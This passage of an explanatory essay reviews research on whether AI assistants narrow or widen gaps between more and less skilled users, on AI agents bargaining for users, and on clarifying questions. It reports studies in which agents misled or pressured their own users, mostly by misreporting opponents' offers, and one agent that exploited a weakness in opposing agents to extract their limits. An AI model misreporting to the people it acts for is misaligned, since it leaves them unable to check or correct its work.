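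The third case is an observational study that covers many more people. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python, then applied it to code that developers posted on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They compared each developer's output in periods of heavier and lighter AI use, after allowing for trends that affected everyone. The published version (2026) covers 160,097 developers and estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the US and raised output by 3.6 per cent. Experienced developers became more productive, but early-career developers showed no significant benefit, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute where some of the work took place.

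In the earlier version, Daniotti and colleagues found that people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41 per cent of their code, compared with 28 per cent for the most experienced, so avoiding AI does not explain why the beginners lost out. However, developers may use more AI when they have more to do, and the researchers acknowledge that their design is not ideal for identifying causes. The output measure counts contributions but does not assess their quality. Beginners may also have finished the same work with fewer mistakes or in less time, which the count would not show.

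### Does it matter who specifies the task?

Otis and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the kind of task studied. They argue that most earlier studies used narrow, well-defined tasks, for which people could often use the AI's output with little change. Running a business is a broad, vague task, so owners have to decide which problem to tackle and which advice to follow.

A gap should narrow when someone else has already supplied most of the specification. A customer who writes that her parcel has not arrived, for example, has in effect written the request, and the support agent's assistant can read it. A gap should widen when users have to work out for themselves what to ask. This distinction would also make a restricted version of premise 4 defensible, because experiments with a set brief would not have tested the skill the argument is about.

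Otis and colleagues' explanation combines two factors: whether somebody else has set the task, and whether the user can hand in the assistant's answer almost unchanged. These do not always occur together, so the table sorts the studies by both. It also includes another result, cited by Cruces and colleagues, in which the gap narrowed. In three trials, 4,867 software developers used a coding assistant in their normal work. They completed 26 per cent more tasks on average, and the less experienced developers gained most.

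| Work | Who set the task | Could people use the answer as it came? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | The customer | Mostly | Narrowed |
| Professional writing | Researchers | Yes | Narrowed |
| Consulting tasks | Researchers | Mostly | Narrowed |
| Office problem in Argentina | Researchers | Yes | Narrowed |
| Software, company trials | Developers and employers | Partly | Narrowed |
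| Software on GitHub | Mostly developers | Partly | Widened |
| Debating | Researchers | No | Widened |
| Small businesses in Kenya | Owners | No | Widened |

Two rows do not fit the idea that a set task narrows the gap. Debaters were assigned a topic and side, but the gap between them widened. The gap between developers in the company trials narrowed, even though they were doing their own jobs and had to decide when to use the assistant. The idea could still hold for the developers, because a coding assistant can read the surrounding code, which supplies much of the specification. The debaters' result is harder to explain by their having to decide which arguments to ask for, because the consultants also had to decide what to ask for and their gap narrowed.

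The results from Kenya seem to fit the explanation, since the task was open and the gap widened. But the owners who did badly asked much the same questions as those who did well, so the gap apparently widened for a different reason.

A slightly better predictor is whether people could use the answer directly. It correctly sorts every row except the two about software, where it makes no clear prediction. A debater, for example, can't paste ChatGPT's text into a live rebuttal, and a shopkeeper can't carry out 24 suggestions at once. But it is easy to find a pattern in eight results after seeing them, so this is little more than a reason to test the idea.

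No row describes a user who, like Colin, has to specify the task but can then use the answer without changing it. Nobody has told his assistant about the phone calls or the mould, but once the letter is written he only has to sign it. The experiments, whether they narrowed or widened the gap, are therefore weak evidence about whether an assistant would narrow it for him.

### Ceilings, difficulty and judgement

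A gap can also shrink because scores have a maximum. If the best possible mark is ten, someone who would have scored nine anyway can gain only one point. Cruces and colleagues checked for this and found that 21 per cent of the more educated and 13 per cent of the less educated got close to full marks with the assistant. Those shares are too small to explain all of the narrowing, but the maximum may have slightly limited the more educated group's gains. When an independent researcher ranked the answers by comparing them in pairs, which sets no maximum mark, the gap narrowed by a similar amount.

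The choice of scale still affects how large the narrowing looks. Without the assistant, 49.5 per cent of the less educated and 64.7 per cent of the more educated found the root cause of the boss's problem. With it, 84.1 and 88.1 per cent did, so the gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 4. But the less educated were 1.43 times as likely as the more educated to miss the cause without the assistant, and still 1.34 times as likely with it. An employer who cares about who makes the remaining mistakes will therefore see much less improvement than one who cares about the average reply.

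How hard a task is for people probably doesn't determine whether AI widens or narrows the gap, although debating and running a business both seem harder than writing a press release. About half of the less educated Argentines failed to find the root cause on their own, yet the assistant helped them most. Consulting is hard too. A task that is hard for people narrows the gap as long as the AI can do it.

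The ability to judge advice explains more. It fits the results for both the Kenyan owners and the debaters, because the scholarship students' evidence became much more credible while the other students' evidence, if anything, became slightly less so. Early versions of ChatGPT often invented references, so a student who could not recognise a false one might have been better off without ChatGPT.

Judgement hardly mattered in the Argentine experiment. Among people who got help with most of the task, those who spent little time on it scored 1.97 standard deviations above the baseline and those who spent longer scored 1.88, which is not a significant difference. Pasting in the assistant's answer worked about as well as thinking it over, presumably because the answer was usually right. In Kenya each owner received sound and unsound suggestions together, so people who accepted whatever sounded reasonable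 did worse.

Judgement and specification are easy to confuse because people who know a subject are likely to be good at both. An owner who understands her customers can describe them to the assistant and can also see that a discount would not attract more of them. The Kenyan messages suggest that judgement mattered more in that trial, but they do not show which matters more in general.

### What happens as AI improves

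Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, argue that the same mechanism can lead AI to either reduce or increase inequality. Of the ten studies they list, seven found that AI reduced inequality, and three (the Kenyan trial, the debating competition and an experiment on investment analysis) found that AI increased it.

In the simplest version of their model, a job consists of two tasks that depend on each other. A worker with skill *L*₁ in the first task and *L*₂ in the second produces

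Y = √(L₁ × L₂)

AI can do the first task with capability *A*. A worker uses it only if it is better at the task than they are, so *L*₁ becomes the larger of *L*₁ and *A*. Suppose the first task is drafting and the second is knowing what the draft should achieve. A weaker worker has skills of 1 and 4 at these tasks, and a stronger worker has 4 and 16.

| AI's skill at drafting | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
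|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

At first only the weaker worker benefits, so the difference shrinks. Once the AI drafts better than either worker, the stronger one uses it too and gains more from each improvement because they better understand what the draft is for. The difference grows back to 6 and then beyond. The ratio falls from 4 to 2 and stays there, so in this example AI eventually widens the absolute gap but never the relative one.

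The example assumes that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. The result is different if the weaker worker is bad only at drafting. A plumber who writes poorly but understands boilers might overtake an articulate colleague who doesn't understand them. Comparing only the size of the gap before and after could hide that they had changed places.

Benzell and Myers think this may be why most experiments have found narrowing. People who are good at one mental skill are usually good at others (in one American sample, maths and verbal test scores correlated at 0.61), and the AI in these studies was often better than the weakest workers but not the best. If so, a narrowing found with GPT-4.1 might not last with the much stronger models now available. The more educated Argentines also gained from the assistant, which suggests it was already better than many of them at part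 of the task. By this reasoning, further improvement in that part alone would eventually help them more.

The model assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are, a limitation Benzell and Myers acknowledge. Under that assumption, access can't make anyone worse off, so the model can't explain why it left the struggling Kenyan owners worse off. The AI's capability alone can't explain the pattern either, because early versions of ChatGPT narrowed the gap between professional writers and widened the gap between debaters in the same period.

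Benzell and Myers's most useful finding for specification is that the shortest path to equality is for AI to improve at all the tasks together. An assistant that became a better writer but no better at finding what a user has left out would help Colin at first and might later help Ruth more. If it also became good at finding the missing facts, Ruth would lose most of that later advantage.

### An experiment that could decide

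To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary who specifies the task independently of whether people can use the answer directly. They could first use different tasks to test how well participants specify what they want and how well they judge advice, and then give everyone a tenant's problem like Colin's.

For half the participants, the assistant would already have the tenant's file and a statement of what the tenant wants. The others would have the file themselves, with the important facts mixed among irrelevant ones, and the assistant would know only what they told it. Within each half, some participants would need a letter they could send as the assistant wrote it, and the rest would have to choose one of a dozen suggested courses of action. To make the baseline realistic, a comparison group would do each version without the assistant but with whatever else they normally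 use.

If specification matters more than judgement, the assistant should narrow the gap less, or even widen it, when participants have to supply the facts, even if they can send the letter unedited. If judgement matters more, the gap should widen when participants have to choose, even if the assistant already has the file. Housing lawyers could mark the results by comparing them in pairs, which would reduce score ceilings. Running the experiment with both an older and a current model would test whether assistants go from narrowing the gap to widening it as AI improves.

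The experiment would need roughly 3,400 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the two kinds of brief. This estimate assumes the same precision as in Argentina, where the change in the education gap had a standard error of 0.122 with 1,174 people. Testing each model separately with the same chance of detection would take about twice as many participants. Having each person do several tasks would reduce the number needed.

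### Equal use and unequal adoption

All of this concerns people who have the same assistant. In a whole population some people don't use one, so the gap can widen even if the assistant helps disadvantaged users more. In the invented letter scores from earlier, equal use halved the gap by raising the advantaged group from 7 to 9 and the disadvantaged group from 3 to 7. If only 80 per cent of the advantaged and 30 per cent of the disadvantaged use the assistant, and those users gain as much as before, the group averages become 8.6 and 4.2, and the gap grows from 4 points to 4.4.

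- Advantaged group: 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 8.6
- Disadvantaged group: 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2

The gap is now 4.4 points, up from 4 before anyone had an assistant. In general, the gap widens when the advantaged group's rate of use multiplied by its gain is greater than the disadvantaged group's. Here disadvantaged users gain twice as much, so the gap widens if they are less than half as likely as advantaged users to use the assistant.

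The corresponding threshold for the Argentine results is about two thirds (0.834 / 1.242). American high-school graduates are well below it, with 30 per cent using AI for work at least monthly, compared with 74 per cent of people with graduate degrees. If those rates applied in Argentina and users gained as much as the people offered the assistant did, the more educated group's lead would rise from 0.548 to about 0.79 standard deviations. This is only an illustration, because the two countries' education groups differ, but it shows that unequal adoption could outweigh a strong equalising effect.

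Even in the experiment, adoption was slightly unequal. Cruces and colleagues report that, among people offered the assistant, 86 per cent of the more educated and 81 per cent of the less educated used it. The less educated group's gain works out to roughly 1.8 standard deviations for each additional person who used AI. If another five per cent of them had used it, their average might have risen by about 0.09 standard deviations, more than half of the more educated group's remaining lead. The less educated may have lost about as much by not using the assistant as by writing vaguer requests.

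Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the studies that found narrower gaps gave everyone the same task, whereas people's actual jobs differ. An assistant could make a receptionist and a lawyer almost equally good at answering a customer's email without bringing their incomes closer, because little of the lawyer's income comes from answering email.

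## Agents that bargain on a user's behalf

So far, Colin has lost nothing when Ruth's assistant did better work for her. He can lose if they bargain through AI agents, which are assistants that carry out many steps on their own. Suppose Ruth is selling Colin a used car. A dealer would give her $18,000 for it and would charge Colin $22,000 for a similar one. If they agree on a price *P*, Ruth gains *P* − 18,000 and Colin gains 22,000 − *P*, so their gains always add up to $4,000. If better instructions get Ruth's agent another $500, that money comes from Colin, and the difference between their gains shifts by $1,000 in her favor. An assistant that made them both better at bargaining by the same amount would not change the price. They share only an interest in reaching a deal, since neither gains anything without one.

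Delegation also makes mistakes harder to correct. When an assistant drafts a letter for Colin, he can read it and add a missing date before sending it. But if his agent agrees on a price for a car overnight, he finds out what he forgot to tell it only after he has bought the car.

### One car, one goal, many instructions

The dealer prices come from *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra. Each participant wrote instructions for one buying agent and one selling agent, which then bargained with other participants' agents over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in many situations, showed good and bad examples, and let people simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting. Everyone had the same goal, because each participant's bonus was their average gain as buyer and seller, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents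 always split the difference would earn $2, and nobody could earn more than $4.

An agent's results depended heavily on who had written its instructions, even across different opponents, so they did not vary only because a language model writes something slightly different each time. Embeddings of the instructions, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, explained 63 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent.

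The agents had no information about the writers, so personal characteristics could affect the price only through the text. If both figures describe the same variation, about 46 of the 63 points were unrelated to any characteristic the researchers measured. But 63 per cent may be too high. An embedding usually contains hundreds of numbers or more, and a statistical model with that many inputs can fit chance patterns in the data, which researchers can detect by testing it on texts it hasn't seen. Imas's slides give both percentages without reporting such a test or the number of participants.

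Other people bargained over the same car directly, and their outcomes varied, if anything, less than the agents' did. This counts against the idea that AI will make everyone's deals alike. It is only indirect evidence for premise 4, because more variation between individuals doesn't necessarily mean a wider gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect from the one they had in direct bargaining, so some people who do badly in person may do better through an agent.

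Imas and colleagues suggest that what they call *machine fluency*, the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective, may become a new source of inequality. Their experiment probably measured other things too. Participants already had the facts and the goal, so their instructions differed mainly in strategy, and someone who knew how to haggle could have done well without any special skill with AI. With at most $4 at stake, some people may also have made little effort. The experiment gave participants little chance to make the mistake Colin is most likely to make, which is omitting a fact that only he knows.

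They call a related risk *specification hazard*. Instructions to an agent, like any contract, leave some cases uncovered, and the user can't inspect the objective that guides the agent in those cases. The outcome therefore depends less on well-designed incentives than on whether the agent is aligned. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar failure from another study. A buyer hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent bought it for $900, which would have been a success if the buyer had simply wanted a discount.

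### Which instructions won

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in several scenarios, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. There were 180,098 negotiations, counting a preliminary round. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

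Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents in negotiations that covered several issues. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they more often failed to reach one. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told that only winning mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value", did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

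The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to prepare for each negotiation. It worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered, when to walk away and what the other side might want, and it kept this reasoning hidden from its opponent. It earned more points than any other agent in the negotiations over several issues, and only one agent left its opponents more satisfied.

That checklist requires no private knowledge, so a developer could build it into every agent. NegoMate would then lose its advantage in haggling over a price, though agents that prepared well could still find more trades that benefit both sides. Another successful agent exploited a technical weakness in its opponents to make them reveal their limits. Few ordinary users would know how to do this, but developers can defend against it without teaching users anything.

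The competition is weaker evidence about what a person selling a car should write in their agent's instructions. The ranking counted how satisfied the opponent was, which favours warmth, but a seller who will never meet the buyer again may care only about the price. The competition also didn't randomly assign warmth, so the people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. A landlord's agent might therefore lose little by being cold to a tenant with nowhere else to live.

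### An office market where tone made no difference

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) seems to contradict the car experiment. In December 2025 the company set up a market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then haggled on Slack, and the employees could not intervene.

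Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals from one of the Opus runs were real. Agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and employees brought in the goods to exchange them.

The table compares Anthropic's estimates for a stronger model with those for instructions to bargain aggressively.

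| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 (p = 0.275) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The model's effect on prices was large relative to the average sale price of about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Stanford HAI reports a smaller disadvantage in retail price negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more.

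Employees did not seem to notice which model they had. They rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A person can judge whether $38 for a broken bike sounds reasonable, but can't tell that another agent would have got $65.

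### Why the two experiments disagree

Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, and acknowledged some tension with Imas and colleagues' results. But the car experiment related outcomes to the whole text of the instructions, while Anthropic tested only whether they asked for aggression. The MIT results suggest that aggression leads to better terms in some negotiations and no deal in others, so instructions could matter a great deal even if aggression made no difference on average.

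Anthropic's seller estimate also leaves out any effect that instructions might have through the asking price. Items from aggressive sellers sold for roughly $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. When Anthropic accounted for that, the difference fell to the $0.95 in the table. An asking price is part of a specification, possibly the most useful part. But people who asked for more may have owned better things, so the $6 doesn't show that naming a high price helped.

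The small sample is also a problem. Many employees had both models, so Anthropic could compare the models precisely, but it could only compare people who gave aggressive instructions with people who didn't. Judging by its p-value, the buyer estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −$3.30 to +$4.50. Aggressive instructions might therefore have saved buyers more than the stronger model did, or cost them more than it saved.

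The interview may have helped by giving everyone a reasonably complete set of instructions. In the car experiment, people had examples but had to write their own playbook, so some could more easily do it badly. This explanation is plausible, but Project Deal can't confirm it because everyone had an interview. The interviews also missed some things, and one agent bought its user exactly the same snowboard he already owned.

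The setting probably also reduced the differences. People who work at an AI company are likely to be unusually similar in machine fluency. They were also trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent not to seem like "a haggler". With more than 500 items on offer, an agent that couldn't agree with one seller could often try another, whereas an agent negotiating over the Camry had only one possible partner.

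The difference in measures and the small sample are enough to explain the conflict, even if the interview had no effect. A direct test would randomly assign half the participants to be interviewed and the other half to write instructions on a blank page, then have their agents bargain with each other. If the interview compensates for poor machine fluency, outcomes should depend less on the individual participant in the interviewed half.

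The finding on better models is easier to reconcile with Project Deal. Imas and colleagues report that better models made "not much of a difference" in the car experiment. If both sides' agents improved together, neither would gain an advantage. Opus could profit in Project Deal because it was often bargaining with Haiku.

### Access, quality and instruction

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three dimensions of unequal access to AI agents: whether someone has an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They add that people with identical agents can still get unequal results, because some people are better at operating them. Project Deal randomly varied the quality of the agent, while the car experiment was about differences in instruction. Neither had people without an agent bargain against people with one.

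Suppose Colin negotiates a rent increase with a company that owns a thousand flats. He might have no agent, or a cheaper one than the company's. Giving him the same model would remove that disadvantage, but the company could still have better instructions, perhaps because it paid an expert to write them. It could also run many copies of its agent against simulated tenants and keep the instructions that worked best. The participants in the car experiment could test their instructions too, but they had to think of improvements themselves.

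Sharp and colleagues also describe how agents could reduce inequality. If everyone had a capable agent, consumers could compare prices and detect deceptive sales practices on a scale that is impossible now. But they doubt that earlier findings of narrower gaps between workers will carry over to agents that manage whole tasks, because those findings come from tools that people used while doing the work themselves. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't estimate the size of these effects.

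Bargaining gives a specific reason for the same doubt. In the Argentine office experiment, one person's better answer didn't leave anyone else worse off. When two agents divide a fixed sum, however, a weaker bargainer gains only if their agent reduces the other side's advantage. It might do so by haggling competently for someone who hates haggling. But once both agents haggle competently, any remaining advantage comes from differences in their models and instructions.

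### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Users can get an AI's help without handing over the whole negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same AI. An adviser suggests a move that the user can accept or change, a coach comments on the user's own proposed move, and a delegate acts for the user. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each person played one game with each kind of help.

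Without AI, groups achieved about 54 per cent of the greatest possible total gain. Access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, a coach by 2.6 and an adviser by 0.6. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, but not after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). Yet 44 per cent of participants said they would choose the adviser if they played again, and 19 per cent the delegate.

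Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". The AI adviser tended to propose larger trades that were good for both sides, but people sent its offers unchanged only about 71 per cent of the time and often made more cautious ones instead. So the ability to correct an agent isn't always valuable. But the game defined what each chip was worth, so users had no private facts or goals to explain. In a flat search, by contrast, a user who rejects a flat because it is too far from her mother's is acting on something the agent couldn't have known.

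The trading game also suggests that a better agent doesn't always hurt the other side. In groups with access to a delegate, players who didn't use it to make offers gained 21.6 per cent more than players in games without AI. This difference is also not significant after correction (p = 0.16), but it makes sense because a good proposal in this game can benefit both traders. The same can be true of rent negotiations if, for example, the tenant cares about a long lease and the landlord cares about the date of payment.

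*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit from involving the user, but its users were simulated by a language model. Across seven bargaining games and eight models, an agent earned 13.7 per cent more on average when it could consult its user than when it had only a written description of the user's preferences. Consulting the user only before the negotiation raised earnings by 7.0 per cent. The largest gains were in games about dividing a single sum of money, where they came at the other side's expense. Consultation made no significant difference in two games that involved trading several kinds of goods.

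A drawback of consultation was that agents sometimes misled or improperly pressured their own users. This happened in 14.3 per cent of negotiations with a user present, usually because the agent misreported what the other side had offered. The rate ranged from 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Users could not see the negotiation, so they could not check the agent's reports, and a false report could lead even a skilled user to give the agent the wrong correction.

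The simulated users, all played by GPT-5.6 Terra, could also answer their agents' questions more clearly than many real people would. When Pan and colleagues had the user reply only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. If Colin answered his agent that way because he didn't know what to ask for, being consulted would help him little.

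## When an assistant should ask, and how it can learn to

Consulting the user helped a bargaining agent only when the user had something definite to tell it, and much the same applies to an assistant writing a letter about damp. If Colin's assistant asks when he first reported the mould, he can probably find the date in his phone's call log, and the letter improves. Premise 5 is that assistants, as developers now train them, will not correct the disadvantage of people who specify badly. Its truth therefore depends largely on whether assistants ask such questions and users can answer them.

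### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is how much better the expected result becomes if the assistant asks a question and the user answers it. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* the question, *o* the user's answer, *y* the assistant's output, and *U*(*y*) its value to the user. E is a probability-weighted average. The last term is the best result the assistant can expect if it acts now. The term before it is the best result it can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same letter, as would be the case if the assistant asked Colin what colour his curtains are.

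Suppose a letter is worth 10 to a tenant if the assistant guesses the missing details correctly and 2 if it guesses wrongly, and that the time and effort of answering a question takes 1 off that value. The assistant's best guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right when Colin makes a vague request, so his letter is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average. Ruth's precise request raises the chance to 95 per cent and the average value to 9.6.

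If the assistant asks Colin and he knows the answer, he gets 10 − 1 = 9. His answer adds 3.2, before subtracting the 1 he loses by being asked. Ruth's answer to the same question would add only 0.4, which is less than she would lose by being asked, so the assistant should not ask her. If Colin knows the answer only half the time, and the assistant uses its guess when he doesn't, he gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.8 − 1 = 7.4 on average.

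| What the assistant does | Colin | Ruth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses for both | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| Asks only Colin, who can answer | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks only Colin, who can answer half the time | 7.4 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Asks both, and both can answer | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The last row has the smallest gap, but only because asking Ruth a question she didn't need leaves her worse off. This is a poor way to reach equality, and the question would annoy her.

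More generally, if the guess is right with probability *p* and the user can answer with probability *q*, the question is worth asking when 8 × *q* × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1. If the user can always answer, the assistant should ask whenever its guess is less than 87.5 per cent likely to be right. For Colin's request, it should ask if he has at least a 31 per cent chance of knowing the answer. The assistant therefore needs reasonable estimates of both probabilities.

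The example also assumes that the assistant needs only one answer, but some questions are valuable mainly because they help the assistant choose what to ask next. Whether Colin rents from the council or a private landlord might barely change the first draft, but it determines which complaints procedure applies and so which later questions are useful. An assistant that judged each question only by its immediate effect would ask too few questions.

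### Why assistants guess

Preference training does little to reward clarifying questions, because raters usually judge only the next reply. They can see the benefit of a finished letter at once, but a question helps only after the user has answered and the assistant has replied again, so raters have to imagine its benefit. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why assistants settle on one reading of an ambiguous request.

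Following the majority of raters makes the problem worse. Suppose ten people ask who won the football championship, and seven mean American football while three mean soccer. The seven will prefer a direct answer about American football over a clarifying question, so that answer wins the majority, even though a question would have got all ten people what they wanted.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a programming example in which a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains a complete program that also converts the text to lower case and strips out punctuation, which the user never mentioned. The other asks how the user wants the text split and how the program should handle errors. An automatic judge rated the complete program as more helpful, but only the conversation that began with questions ended in code that passed every test. Wu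 and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate their method, but it closely matches Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

More systematic evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). Grounding is the linguist's term for what people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other, such as asking what someone meant. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and saved ten versions of it during each stage of training. They had each version play the supporter in transcripts of emotional-support conversations and checked whether it asked questions at the same points as the human supporter.

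Training on example conversations made no clear difference to how well the model agreed with human supporters about when to ask questions, but agreement fell as preference training went on. The correlation between the amount of preference training and agreement was −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.70 for follow-up questions, which ask for more information about something the listener has already understood. The training data may explain the decline, since questions appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers and 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. AI raters chose the preferred answers, but models trained on human preferences also made fewer attempts to establish shared understanding after that training.

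The evidence that preference training makes questions rarer is stronger for follow-up questions than for clarifying ones. After preference training, follow-ups fell from 20 to 16 per cent of Mistral's replies, compared with 28 per cent of the human supporters' replies. Clarifying questions went from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the human supporters. The change in Mistral's rate was well within the margin of error. Preference training seems to have made the model worse at choosing when to clarify, but the study can't show that it made clarifying questions rarer.

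Telling a model to ask questions is not a good remedy. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, its follow-ups rose from 11 to 42 per cent of replies, well above the human rate, but it still often asked at the wrong points.

### How often models ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed real conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They report that the assistants were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison were the assistants' own users, who clarified in 6 per cent of their turns, compared with 2 per cent for the assistants. In a third dataset, people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns, so a low rate is not in itself a sign of failure.

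Users corrected the assistant or rephrased their requests in about 23 per cent of their turns with the AI assistants, compared with 7 per cent with the people playing assistants. The AI assistants also gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the people. An assistant can avoid asking by covering several possible meanings at once, but the user then has to find the part that applies. Some of these differences could be due to the different tasks in the three datasets. In WildChat, the researchers labelled the opening turn as a correction or something similar in 12 per cent of conversations. After such a turn, the chance that the user's next one would be another rose to 30 per cent.

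Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 WildChat requests, including "What causes tailbone pain?". They trained a small model to predict from a request alone whether the user would later have to clarify, correct the assistant or ask for more. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a question in response to about 2 per cent of the requests that seemed to need one, and went straight to an answer for 96 per cent of those that didn't. The predictor was only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.61 where guessing scores 0.5, though the researchers kept only requests whose outcome it had got right. Someone who asks about tailbone pain also may not want a question back before hearing any causes.

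Two studies from the first half of 2026 include newer models. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge whether it is ambiguous, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. Claude models asked most often, but for only about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions. If a model can already detect ambiguity, developers may need to focus more on changing what training rewards than on improving the model's abilities.

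*LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks for AI agents and let the agents question a simulated user. In trials where the agent asked a question, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification 38 per cent of the time, while Gemini models asked for too little 31 per cent of the time. The most common fault across all models was combining several questions into one. Because the percentages leave out trials in which an agent never asked, they don't measure how often agents guessed.

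So Premise 5 was largely true of chat assistants until recently, at least about asking. Agents that can pause to consult the user already behave differently, and sometimes ask too often. These figures don't cover models released since mid-2026. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now tell their models to ask when it matters.

### Rewarding the end of the conversation

Zhang and colleagues proposed rating a clarifying question only after someone has answered it. They used real Google queries for which human annotators had found more than one correct answer. Each answer stands for a user who meant something different. The model asks a question, a simulated version of each user answers it, and the model replies to each of them. The researchers then compare asking with answering directly by counting how many users got the answer they wanted. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn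 to ask needlessly.

This improved a combined measure of how correct and complete the model's answers were by about 5 per cent over standard preference training. The model's decisions about when to ask became 3 per cent more accurate. These gains are modest, and a factual query has only a few possible readings, whereas Colin's letter could be written in countless ways.

CollabLLM applies the same idea to longer conversations. Before scoring a reply, the training procedure continues the conversation for a few turns with a simulated user. The score for the whole conversation is roughly

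R = S + J − min(λT, 1)

where *S* is success at the task, such as whether the code passes its tests, *J* is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and *T* is the amount of text the user has to read and write. The constant λ sets how heavily length counts. A question can now earn a high score if it leads to a better result, but asking has a cost.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and tested it with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person used the original model, the original model with an instruction to ask questions, or the trained model. People who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than those who used the original and took 10.4 per cent less time. They also finished 15.6 per cent faster than people who used the model instructed to ask questions. One person who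 used the instructed model complained that it had "asked me the same questions over and over".

The time saved is less impressive than it sounds, because everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, even if they liked the original model's first draft. The trial therefore measures how well the assistants sustain a long collaboration, and may exaggerate the benefit for people who would normally stop after one reply.

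Wu and colleagues also gave the trained model a reading-comprehension test it had not been trained for. Some of the questions were ambiguous.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 53% | 28% |

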